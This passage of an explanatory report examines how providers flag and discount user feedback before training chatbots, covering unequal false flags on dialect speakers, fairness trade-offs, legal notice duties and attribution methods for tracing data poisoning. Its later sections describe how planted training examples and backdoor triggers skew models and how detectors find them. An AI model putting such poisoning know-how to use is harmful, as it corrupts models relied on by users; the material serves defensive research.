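*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge safety. For most groups, it found rules that identify examples the group considered unsafe but the majority labelled safe. A model trained on majority labels wouldn't learn these distinctions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a similar problem in hate-speech labels and hypothesised, without testing it, that the problem extends to reward models. Each post had only three annotators, so the study couldn't distinguish dissenting annotators who held different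 values from those who misread the post.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia which answers to locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Three people judged three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only the most popular one would discard another that most raters accepted. However, raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The 79% therefore shows that several answers were often acceptable, but not that a distinct minority preferred the discarded ones. The team also didn't train a model, so the study didn't measure how discarding those answers would affect one.

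A developer can also filter raters without comparing them with one another, as Ghafouri and colleagues did when they removed people whose own ratings were inconsistent. Such a filter could keep both the pharmacist, whose votes are unusual but consistent, and the promoter, who reliably votes for the same brand.

### Automated data cleaning and fairness

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023) studied altering unusual data, a milder treatment than excluding it. They used five datasets about people's income, credit and health. Standard software flagged missing values, outliers and labels that were probably wrong, then filled the gaps, replaced outliers with the average or most common value, and flipped the suspicious labels.

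Guha and colleagues found that, across more than 26,000 model evaluations, cleaning the data usually made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness. When it did, it was more likely to reduce fairness than improve it. They measured fairness by comparing precision and recall (the share of real positive cases that a model finds) between privileged and disadvantaged groups, such as white people and others.

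The software didn't generally flag disadvantaged groups more often. These groups had more missing values in most comparisons, but in four of the six comparisons for label errors, the software flagged a larger share of the privileged group. A provider therefore can't assume that a filter has fair effects just because it flags groups equally often. The study used tables of personal records, and similar repairs could affect user feedback differently.

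### The exclusion loop

Excluding a group could also make its members look more suspicious later. Suppose a provider flags the dialect speaker and most people who write like her, then ignores their votes. The model doesn't learn what they want, and training on everyone else's votes may make its answers suit them even less. Their next votes will then differ more from the model's predictions, which raises their influence scores and gives the provider another reason to flag them.

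This could happen in the vote-averaging model. Suppose the model estimates from 4 earlier votes that the probability of users approving of an answer in dialect is 0.2, and dialect speakers always give such answers a thumbs up. If the next vote comes from a dialect speaker, its influence is (1 − 0.2)/5 = 0.16.

If the provider counts the dialect speakers' votes, each one raises the estimate and adds to the number of earlier votes. After ten of them, another vote would move the estimate by only 0.015. If the provider scores their votes but doesn't train on them, every new vote still scores 0.16. If training on other people's votes lowers the estimate to 0.1, the score rises to 0.18. In this model, the dialect speakers' votes stop looking unusual only if the provider counts them.

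Some of the steps have evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues and Malkani both found that a shared model can serve contributors worse when it doesn't learn from them. For the later steps, *FUSE* (2026) considers a similar case, a form of federated learning that enlarges the updates of participants whom the model serves badly so that it will improve for them. An honest participant with poor results may then send an update as large as an attacker's, and the server can't tell them apart by size alone. The parallel is only partial because this method enlarges the updates on purpose, while in the loop they would grow by accident.

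None of these studies measures the whole loop, in which a provider excludes a group, retrains the model, and checks whether the group's new ratings look more suspicious. Krum makes a new selection in every round, so an experiment could track whether a rejected participant's updates move further from the others. Wang and colleagues report how often Krum and Multi-Krum selected each participant, but selection frequency doesn't measure how far apart the updates were.

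The loop may also be weak in practice. If the provider flags one dialect speaker in a hundred, the other ninety-nine can still teach the model. The danger is greater for the pharmacist's drug, because only a handful of people vote on it. Users may also stop voting, especially if they notice that their votes change nothing. In one of Malkani's tests, the largest centre had so much weight that it determined the result alone. Accuracy at the other five fell by at most 0.7 points when they left, so they had little reason to take part.

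### When removing data helps everyone

Removing influential data is useful when the data are malicious. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, attackers with wrong labels reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 14%, compared with about 85% with either filter. A model with such low accuracy is of little use to anyone, including participants with unusual data.

A provider can also filter data and try to improve fairness directly. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) planted malicious examples in two datasets and used clustering to find anomalies. This filter improved accuracy, as did a separate step that cleaned up duplicated records. Adding a step to reduce unfairness gave better results overall, although some steps used alone did better on one measure.

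Giving less weight to an honest but unusual contributor can also help, as Malkani's heart disease results show. The table compares averaging with the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter across the hospitals. A relative influence of 1 means Switzerland had its normal share.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy at worst-served hospital | Relative influence of Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
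| Average, hospitals count equally | 70.9% | 66.6% | 1 |
| Median, hospitals count equally | 72.8% | 69.8% | 0.49 |
| Average, weighted by size | 74.3% | 63.0% | 1 |
| Median, weighted by size | 73.8% | 58.8% | 0 |

When hospitals were weighted equally, the median halved Switzerland's influence, and accuracy improved both on average and at the worst-served hospital. When they were weighted by size, the median reduced Switzerland's influence to zero. Average accuracy barely changed, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell by more than 4 points. Reducing a contributor's influence may therefore be better than eliminating it, though the comparison involves only four hospitals and the median also changed the influence of the others.

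A provider can't tell from a small change in average accuracy, like the one Feldman and Zhang found after removing memorized photographs, whether excluding unusual data was harmless. It would also have to test the model on prompts like those of the excluded contributors and find out whether those contributors like the answers. Their votes are the most obvious source of that information, so a provider that excludes the votes from training should at least keep them for testing.

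## When false flags fall unequally on groups of users

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2% of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to people who write in a minority dialect, and an influence flag wrongly marks 8% of those accounts and 0.8% of the rest. For simplicity, the table treats every account as innocent, which is nearly true if manipulators are rare.

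| Group | Accounts | False-positive rate | False flags | Share of all false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 | 17% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.8% | 7,840 | 83% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.94% | 9,440 | 100% |

Dialect speakers are ten times as likely as other users to be falsely flagged. They make up 2% of users but account for 17% of false flags. A provider that checked only the overall false-flag rate, 0.94%, might be satisfied with it. A provider that looked through the flagged accounts might conclude that the flag is unrelated to dialect, because most of those accounts belong to other users.

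Repeated flagging adds to the burden. If the provider flagged accounts anew in each of ten training rounds and its errors were independent, 57% of the dialect speakers would receive at least one false flag, compared with 8% of other users. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who writes in dialect this month will do so again next month. Fewer people would then receive false flags, but those people would receive them repeatedly.

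### Equal error rates and equal precision

To treat the groups equally, a provider could aim for equal false-positive rates, so that an honest dialect speaker is no more likely to be flagged than any other honest user. Or it could aim for equal precision, so that flagged users are equally likely to be guilty in both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that precision tends to matter more to decision-makers, and error rates to the people they judge. A reviewer would care more about how far to trust a flag, and an honest user about her risk of getting one.

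These aims usually conflict if manipulation is more common in one group than in the other. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, using a rearranged version of the formula for precision:

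$$f \;=\; t\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

As before, f is the false-positive rate, t is the share of guilty people caught and b is the base rate. Precision is q. If two groups have the same q and t but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In the court data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. With equal precision and equal catch rates, the false-positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

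The same applies to flags on feedback. Suppose manipulation is rare but ten times as common in one group as in another. If a flag has the same precision in both groups and catches the same share of manipulators in each, its false-positive rate must be about ten times as high in the first group. A provider could equalize the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal, but only by catching about a tenth as large a share of manipulators in the first group as in the second.

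Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate each person's probability of guilt. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are guilty. Innocent people should have the same average score x in both groups, and guilty people should have the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

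$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Since x and y are the same for both groups, b must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x at 0 and y at 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Replacing the software with human reviewers doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

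This conflict excuses a provider less than it might seem to, because it disappears if dialect speakers manipulate as often as everyone else. If flagging catches the same share of manipulators in both groups, false-positive rates of 8% for dialect speakers and 0.8% for everyone else would produce equal precision only if manipulation were about ten times as common among dialect speakers. A provider that defended the gap this way would need evidence of that difference, and it probably doesn't know how common manipulation is even among its users as a whole.

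Base rates of manipulation could differ between groups through no fault of their members. Suppose the mattress firm pays outsiders to vote in a small language. The logs in that language then contain more manipulation, although its speakers are as honest as before. A provider that insisted on equal precision could therefore flag more of the honest speakers.

### Separate cutoffs for separate groups

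The provider could raise the cutoff for dialect speakers until it flags only 0.8% of them, which would reduce their false flags from 1,600 to 160. It could do this without knowing which users are innocent. When manipulators are rare, nearly everyone it flags is innocent, so flagging the same share of each group gives almost equal false-positive rates.

However, it would have to know who belongs to each group. A chatbot may never ask about dialect, race or disability, and guesses can be poor. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (another name for African American Language). The estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with users' self-reported race, partly because many African Americans don't use the dialect, or don't use it everywhere. Dialect itself is easier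 to identify because it shows in the text. But a provider can't identify a blind user who never mentions her screen reader, and it is unlikely to have a category for pharmacists who know about one rare drug.

Refusing to collect group data does not prevent unequal flags either. In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues used, the conflict arises even though the scoring rule never receives a person's group.

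### Toxicity labels and African American English

Sap and colleagues measured unequal false positives in automated moderation. They used two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for hateful, offensive or abusive language. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic. They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes on tweets it hadn't seen.

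| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: called offensive when it wasn't | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: called harmless when it wasn't | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: called abusive when it wasn't | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: called harmless when it wasn't | 4.2% | 30.5% |

On the first collection, overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Crowdworkers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that labelled nearly all of them offensive scored well. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English, even though its false-positive rate there was five times as high.

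These rates count the crowdworkers' labels as correct, but the labels may be biased too. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking new workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. A separate group who also saw the likely dialect said so for 33.1%. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. But the result suggests that part of the bias came from workers judging tweets without knowing the author's dialect.

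*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them, so the problem isn't limited to one dataset. The closest later evidence on AI feedback comes from Mire and colleagues, who note that language models often favour dominant varieties of English, particularly on subjective tasks. Choosing the better of two answers is often subjective. But the 17 reward models they tested lost only 4 percentage points of accuracy on average when the text was in dialect, far less than the gap between 46.3% and 9.0%.

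The toxicity figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate errors in an influence flag. A toxicity classifier responds to words associated with abuse in its training data, whereas an influence score responds to votes that are rare and badly predicted. But the classifier's errors could carry over directly if a provider used it to decide whose feedback to trust. Meta's researchers did something close to this when they used a safety classifier to sort BlenderBot 3 users into adversarial and standard groups. If such a classifier misreads a dialect, it will make that dialect's speakers look hostile without any examination of their votes.

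### Algorithmic flags on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, software flags edits and people decide what to do about them. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies this arrangement on 23 language editions. A model scores each edit from 0 to 1 for the chance that it is damaging, and coloured marks appear beside edits that score above certain cutoffs. Other editors see the marks and may revert (undo) the edit. They can also see whether the edit's author has an account and a user page, and they tend to be more suspicious of people who have neither.

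The team compared edits that scored just below a cutoff with those just above it. The two groups should be almost equal in quality, so a jump in reverts at the cutoff is probably due to the mark. The table gives the average estimates.

| Author and cutoff | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
| No account, "maybe damaging" | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account, "maybe damaging" | 4.6% | 14.3% |
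| No account, "likely damaging" | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Account, "likely damaging" | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Account but no user page, "maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and user page, "maybe damaging" | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" cutoff, flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between people with and without accounts from 18 percentage points to about 6, even though the scoring model was itself biased against people without accounts. The gap narrowed because editors reverted registered users much more often, not because they became more lenient towards those without accounts. Among registered users, flags at the lowest cutoff instead widened the gap between those with and without user pages from under 2 points to almost 11. The study offers several possible explanations for the difference but can't establish which is right.

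TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted how often a third editor undid a revert, as a sign that the revert was unfair. For people without accounts, flags at the "likely damaging" level lowered the share of reverts that were later undone from 3.1% to 2.8%. They take this as evidence that flags made decisions slightly fairer. But the third editor could often see the flag too, and may have been less willing to restore a flagged edit.

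Across all authors, the "maybe damaging" flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert, from under 6% to about 17%, among edits that barely differed. This is probably the most relevant finding for a provider that sends flagged accounts to human reviewers. A reviewer who opens the pharmacist's account because of a high influence score may similarly start out expecting to find something wrong.

The reduction in one bias on Wikipedia is harder to transfer to influence flags. The Wikipedia model learned from examples of damaging edits, and an editor who sees its flag can read the edit and judge the damage. An influence score isn't trained to recognize manipulation, and a reviewer can't see the motive behind a vote. The bias on Wikipedia fell partly because flags drew attention to bad edits by people whom editors usually trusted. An influence flag would do this only if influential majority users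 were often manipulating feedback. The study also covers only edits near the cutoffs, so it doesn't show whether flags made Wikipedia as a whole fairer.

### Is unequal flagging unfair?

As Chouldechova points out, fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Unequal error rates don't settle the matter without an argument such as this:

1. The flag marks people because their feedback resembles a manipulator's.
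2. For some of them, the resemblance comes from a trait tied to a group, such as a dialect or a disability.
3. Getting flagged is a real burden.
4. The provider could protect the model by less burdensome means.
5. It is unfair to burden people because of such a trait when less burdensome means would do.
6. So it is unfair to rely on the flag.

A provider could object to the first premise by saying that the flag rests on something the account did, namely changing the model. That is true, but feedback is meant to change the model, and the promoter's offence is something else. The provider could also say that all screening works by resemblance. A bank may ring a customer about an unusual payment because stolen cards produce unusual payments. Most people don't mind the call, but they would mind if the bank closed their account without asking. Resemblance can justify a closer look even when the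 odds of guilt are low, but it can't justify a penalty at a precision of around 1%.

One reply to the second premise is that the flag ignores who people are. A dialect speaker who votes only on pancake recipes in the standard language is safe, and a majority user with a rare hobby is not. This shows that the provider didn't intend to single out dialect speakers, but dialect speakers may still bear ten times the risk. The premise is also weaker for some groups than for others. TeBlunthuis and colleagues observe that treating newcomers differently doesn't raise the same legal concerns as treating people differently by race or religion. Pharmacists have a weaker complaint of this kind than speakers of a dialect tied to their ethnicity, even if the flag's error rate is the same for both groups. The evidence is also incomplete, because the measured cases involve other kinds of flag.

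A provider can object to the third premise by saying that nobody is entitled to have a rating used, so it could discard 99 of every 100 votes at random without wronging anyone. This is a good objection about single votes, but people can be wronged by how something is handed out even if they had no right to it. If a shop chooses to hold a raffle and quietly removes more tickets from one street than from the others, it cheats the people on that street of an equal chance. Influence flags also remove the votes that would have changed the model most, so a group that loses 8% of its accounts may lose far more than 8% of its influence and get worse answers as a result. The objection also doesn't apply to accusations, because people have a claim not to be falsely accused whether or not anyone uses their ratings.

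The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. If the provider stops flagging accounts that write in dialect, the promoter can ask the chatbot to translate his prompts into dialect and continue. With 100 manipulators spread evenly across the million accounts, only 2 would be among the dialect speakers. If half of the other 98 switch to dialect, there would be 51, or about one in 400 dialect accounts instead of one in 10,000. The dialect speakers would probably suffer most, because votes on prompts in dialect mainly change the answers given to people who write in dialect. For the same reason, the promoter would reach fewer customers, so he might not bother.

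Manipulators could imitate any group that is exempted by name, which is a strong reason not to exempt one. This objection is weaker against measures that are the same for everyone, such as a limit on how much any one account can change the model, or a rule that a flag alone never leads to a penalty, because a manipulator gains nothing under them by posing as a dialect speaker. But these measures may protect the model less well, and premise 5 applies only if they protect it well enough. Many people would accept some unequal flagging if a looser rule would let through false dosing advice that hurt patients.

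### Ignoring a vote, discounting an account and accusing a person

How unfair a false flag is depends on what the provider does with it. The mildest response is to leave only the flagged vote out of the training data. This implies no judgement about the user, and her next vote counts as usual.

Secretly discounting an account goes further, because the provider has formed a lasting view of the person and all her future votes count for less, including those on ordinary topics. The thumbs-up button still works, so she keeps giving feedback, believing that it matters. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* describes a similar practice on social media, where platforms apply sanctions that the people affected can't detect, such as showing their posts to fewer readers. Those people may at least notice that nobody replies, but a chatbot user has no similar clue because even a vote that counts has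 no effect she can see.

The provider has a practical reason to keep flags secret. If it told the promoter that his votes no longer counted, he could open a new account and try different votes until the notices stopped. But secrecy also prevents honest users, who on these figures are the great majority of those flagged, from getting mistaken flags corrected.

Accusing a user means telling her, or others, that she has manipulated the model, or suspending her account for it. She at least learns of the accusation and can answer it, but she may lose a service she depends on, and she has to defend her motives. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that Wikipedia newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to keep contributing, especially if nobody explains why. An honest user who is called a manipulator may well stop voting too.

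### Notice and appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons for certain restrictions. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. They owe a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they act because that information is illegal or breaches their terms, and the action is one of these:

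- They restrict the visibility of specific items, for instance by removing or demoting them.
- They suspend, end or restrict payments.
- They suspend or end the service, in whole or in part.
- They suspend or end the user's account.

Ignoring a vote doesn't appear to fit any of these. Other users never see the vote, so the provider isn't making it less visible. Secretly giving a user's votes less weight probably falls outside the list too, although the same article covers demoting a post. Users whose votes don't count can still press the button and get answers from the chatbot, though a lawyer might argue that they have lost part of the service. CRC's *Obligations for providers of hosting services*, a summary from Bulgaria's communications regulator, describes the duty more loosely than the article does, as covering restrictions on "content or a profile", which might include an account whose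 votes are discounted.

Suspending an account for manipulation fits the list much better, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service. An accusation that leads to no restriction, such as a warning, doesn't.

It isn't clear how far these rules cover chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties due by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT is a hybrid, since it can search the web but often answers without doing so, and that it is not yet known whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. The threshold for the extra duties is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic reported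 being well below it in the six months to October 2025.

The extra duties may do more about unequal flagging than the right to reasons, because a user can't discover a difference between rates of 8% and 0.8% from her own case, however good the explanation. These duties include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights from the service and its algorithmic systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" for this purpose, and note that approved researchers will be able to request data about such risks. If training on votes falls within this scope, a researcher could ask how often a provider flags accounts in different languages.

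Providers can offer appeals beyond what the DSA requires. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page lets users appeal against enforcement action based on their "content or activity", which arguably includes votes. But users can appeal only if they know the provider has acted.

Where a provider does owe users reasons for a restriction, an influence score would be awkward to cite. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a statement of reasons must include the grounds for the restriction and the facts behind it. A high score may establish the fact that a user's votes changed the model more than most people's, but that doesn't breach any ordinary terms of service. The provider would still have to say what the user did wrong, which the score doesn't show.

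Users who appeal can provide evidence that the logs lack. The pharmacist could show his licence and a reference for the dosing interval, and Anna could show the receipt for her mattress. But the promoter might have a receipt too, since the firm could easily supply one. Appeals also take time and effort, and this burden would fall unequally on honest users. At the rates in the opening example, about one in 12 dialect speakers would have to appeal, compared with one in 125 among everyone else.

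## Separating unusual from manipulative feedback with data attribution

A provider would hear fewer appeals if it could tell the pharmacist from the promoter before flagging either. The flag described so far uses only the size of an account's influence. Data attribution can also estimate which answers a vote changed, in which direction, and how many other votes push the same way. Researchers have used this extra information to separate rare examples from errors, and attacks from ordinary data. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued, every such method must make assumptions about the data or the attack. Those assumptions may not hold for honest users with rare needs.

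### Errors, rare cases and cross-influence

Self-influence alone can't separate useful rare votes from mistakes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes high self-influence as typical of both outliers and mislabelled data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) compared self-influence with cross-influence in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research. In their account, a useless rare example, such as a mislabelled photograph, has high self-influence but affects little else. A useful rare example also helps the model with at least one real test case, so its largest cross-influence is high too.

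For feedback, this comparison could clear some harmless users, such as the one who rated an answer about the spelling of a family name.

Data attribution doesn't separate the pharmacist who corrects a dosing interval from the promoter who recommends a mattress, because both change the answers that other people get. They differ in whether the change is an improvement, which the provider can measure only on test cases where someone has already decided the right answer. The provider can look up the dosing interval in a reference book, but not which mattress to recommend.

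The test set, like the trusted examples, has to cover the pharmacist's drug, or his votes will look like mistakes. If 5 prompts in a million concern the drug, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

Harmful cross-influence can also point to the wrong items. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) took single misclassified images and listed the ten training images that contributed most to each error. All ten had deliberately flipped labels for a handwritten digit, but only three did for a chest X-ray, and the other seven included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These are single cases, but X-rays vary in more ways than digits do, and users' requests to a chatbot vary even more.

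*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) concludes, much as Feldman does, that when examples are few and their labels disagree, it's impossible to tell from the data alone which are mistakes and which are useful exceptions. The paper's working definition treats an example as mislabelled if its label has a true probability below some threshold, but it warns that this may not suit tasks where under-represented cases matter most. For example, if 1% of the people who ask a question want the answer in dialect, all their votes would count as errors under a threshold of 2%.

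Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that current research often conflates atypical examples with noise. They describe a proposed check that trains several models and compares their predictions. The models should mostly agree on a rare but valid example and disagree more on an outlier. This might help detect careless clicks, but a planted pattern would probably pass the check, since an attacker needs it to work in any training run.

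### Training on altered copies

Training on more examples of the same kind should make a rare example easier for a model to learn, but more copies of a mislabeled example don't make its label fit. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with randomly flipped and cropped copies of photographs.

They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes. In each training set, 60% of the images were typical, 20% were rare, and 20% were noisy, with randomly shuffled labels. The team defined rarity in two ways. In one version, rare images appeared once and typical images twice. In the other, the rare images were the 20% that an existing score rated least consistent with the rest. During training, the team ranked all the images by the probability the model gave to each image's recorded label.

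Without altered copies, rare and noisy images overlapped heavily at the bottom of the ranking, and by the end of training they were indistinguishable by rank. Altering every image moved the rare ones up and left the noisy ones near the bottom, though the noisy ones began to rise late in training as the model memorized their wrong labels. Altering only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities separated the two groups most clearly. This 20% was selected again on each pass through the data after the first three.

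The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on test images.

| Training set | No altered copies | All images altered | Lowest 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rare by frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rare by consistency | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, rare by frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100, rare by consistency | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the approach that separated the images best did not give the best accuracy. D'souza and colleagues show the separation in plots but don't report how many rare images a cutoff would misclassify. Their frequency version also involves only mild rarity, because an image that appears once among images that appear twice is much less rare than the pharmacist's drug.

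A provider could try something similar with votes by having a language model reword each prompt. A careless clicker's votes often contradict one another, so rewording the prompts wouldn't make the votes easier to predict. But the promoter always votes for the same brand, so rewording his prompts would give the model more examples of a consistent pattern. The method distinguishes learnable votes from unlearnable ones, and a manipulator wants his votes to be easy to learn. Rewording might also put the dialect speaker's prompts into the standard language, which would remove the feature that explains her votes.

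### Predictions that depend on a few examples

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) look for suspicious predictions before they look for suspicious training items. An attacker who can add only a few items needs each one to strongly influence the targeted prediction, whereas most predictions depend weakly on many items.

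They first had to correct a fault in the influence scores. As a model learns to predict a training item, the item's gradient shrinks, so the item may get a low score even though the model learned the pattern from it. They showed this by training a network on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The network then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, but when trained without the 150, its answers were close to random. Yet none of the four standard methods they tried consistently ranked handwritten zeros among the five most influential images. The ten nearly identical votes described earlier have the same problem, because they make one another predictable.

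The correction, called renormalization, divides each gradient by its length. The version that worked best is gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z') \;=\; \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{g_t(z)^{\top} g_t(z')}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(z')\rVert}$$

Here g_t(z) is the gradient of the loss on training item z at a saved point t in training, and g_t(z′) is the corresponding gradient for the prediction z′. The learning rate η_t sets the size of each training step, and b is the number of items used per step. The second fraction is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score therefore means learning z and learning z′ change the model in similar ways.

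The search then scores every training item's influence on each prediction the defender wants to check. For each prediction, it subtracts the median score and divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. It then takes the κ-th highest result, where κ is a small number the defender chooses. If this result is unusually high, at least κ training items dominate the prediction. The defender removes the most influential items and retrains, repeating until the prediction changes.

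In one test, attackers planted 50 examples among about 67,000 phrases from film reviews. The procedure removed 99.6% of the planted examples and 0.02% of the rest, or about 13 clean phrases. In another test, which used photographs, it removed about 131 of 150 planted images and about 49 of 9,850 clean ones. These results are far better than the earlier base-rate arithmetic would suggest, but the team started each test from a prediction they knew was under attack. In separate tests, the search for such predictions worked almost perfectly on three of four attacks, and on the fourth it usually ranked the attacked prediction first.

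Honest feedback about a rare case can look much the same. Many of Feldman and Zhang's test images depended strongly on a single training image, with no attacker involved. A single dominant item wouldn't trigger the search if κ is above 1, but people with rare needs may vote more than once. Suppose κ is 5 and the pharmacist has cast eight votes about his drug, while hardly anyone else has voted on it. The model's answer about the dosing interval then depends mostly on his votes, and the search would rank it near the top. An answer about mattresses might rank lower even if the promoter had changed it, because thousands of honest votes affect it too.

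Hammoudeh and Lowd's main experiments compared attacked predictions with ordinary ones, so they don't show how often the search would pick out honest predictions that depend on a few examples. Their method does have an advantage for someone like the pharmacist, because the reviewer starts with an answer before anyone looks at an account. A reviewer who looks up the dosing interval and finds the model is right can stop there, without forming an opinion of him. This works less well for mattresses, where the reviewer has nothing to look up.

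The search may also miss attacks with fewer than κ items, and attacks so large that their items no longer stand out. Hammoudeh and Lowd's example of such a large attack is 10% of the data, the same share as the planted ratings in one of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. They also warn that an attacker could plant data to trigger the removal of clean items, and suggest a limit on removals, beyond which a person would have to investigate. Without such a limit, a manipulator might be able to get honest users' votes removed.

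### A second score on a neutral input

In federated learning, the influence of honest participants can resemble an attack simply because they have a lot of data with a certain label. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called FLForensics. It applies after training, when someone has found a misclassified input and suspects an attack.

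Suppose the model classifies a picture of a horse as a dog because the picture contains a planted trigger. The attackers' updates made "dog" more likely for this picture. But an honest participant with many pictures of dogs may have made "dog" more likely for almost any picture, including this one. FLForensics therefore gives each participant a second score on a neutral input, which can be random noise, with the same label:

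$$s_i = -\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}, \qquad s'_i = -\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x',y;w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

- x is the suspect input, x′ is the neutral input, and y is the label that the model wrongly gave to x.
- w_t is the shared model in training round t, and g_t^(i) is participant i's update in that round.
- α_t is the learning rate, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model gives label y a high probability.
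- The sums cover the rounds that the server saved and in which participant i took part.

Each term estimates how much participant i's update alone would have lowered the loss, so a high s_i means the participant helped produce the suspect output. Attackers should have a high s and a low s′. Honest participants with many examples of the label should score high on both, and other honest participants should score low on both.

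The server then decides whom to flag in four steps:

1. It divides each score by the range of that score across participants, so that neither score dominates the comparison.
2. It uses a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to group participants with similar pairs of scores. The algorithm works out the number of groups itself.
3. It keeps the groups whose average s is positive.
4. It divides each remaining group's total s′ by its total s, and flags the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all remaining groups combined. It compares participants who fit no group with the same cutoff, one by one.

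For example, suppose 20 attackers each have s = 10 and s′ = 1, and 10 honest participants each have s = 8 and s′ = 8. The attackers' ratio is 0.1 and the honest group's is 1. The combined ratio is 100/280, or about 0.36, so the server flags only the attackers.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics with three attacks on five datasets, four of images and one of tweets. In most tests, 20 of the 100 participants were malicious. The table gives false-positive rates, averaged here over the three attacks. Poison Forensics is an earlier tracing method designed for ordinary training on a single server. The GAS column shows results for Hammoudeh and Lowd's scores combined with a clustering step that Jia and colleagues added.

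| Dataset | Poison Forensics | GAS with clustering | First score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MNIST | 18.3% | 28.8% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 10.9% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 18.8% | 28.1% | 13.5% | 1.0% |

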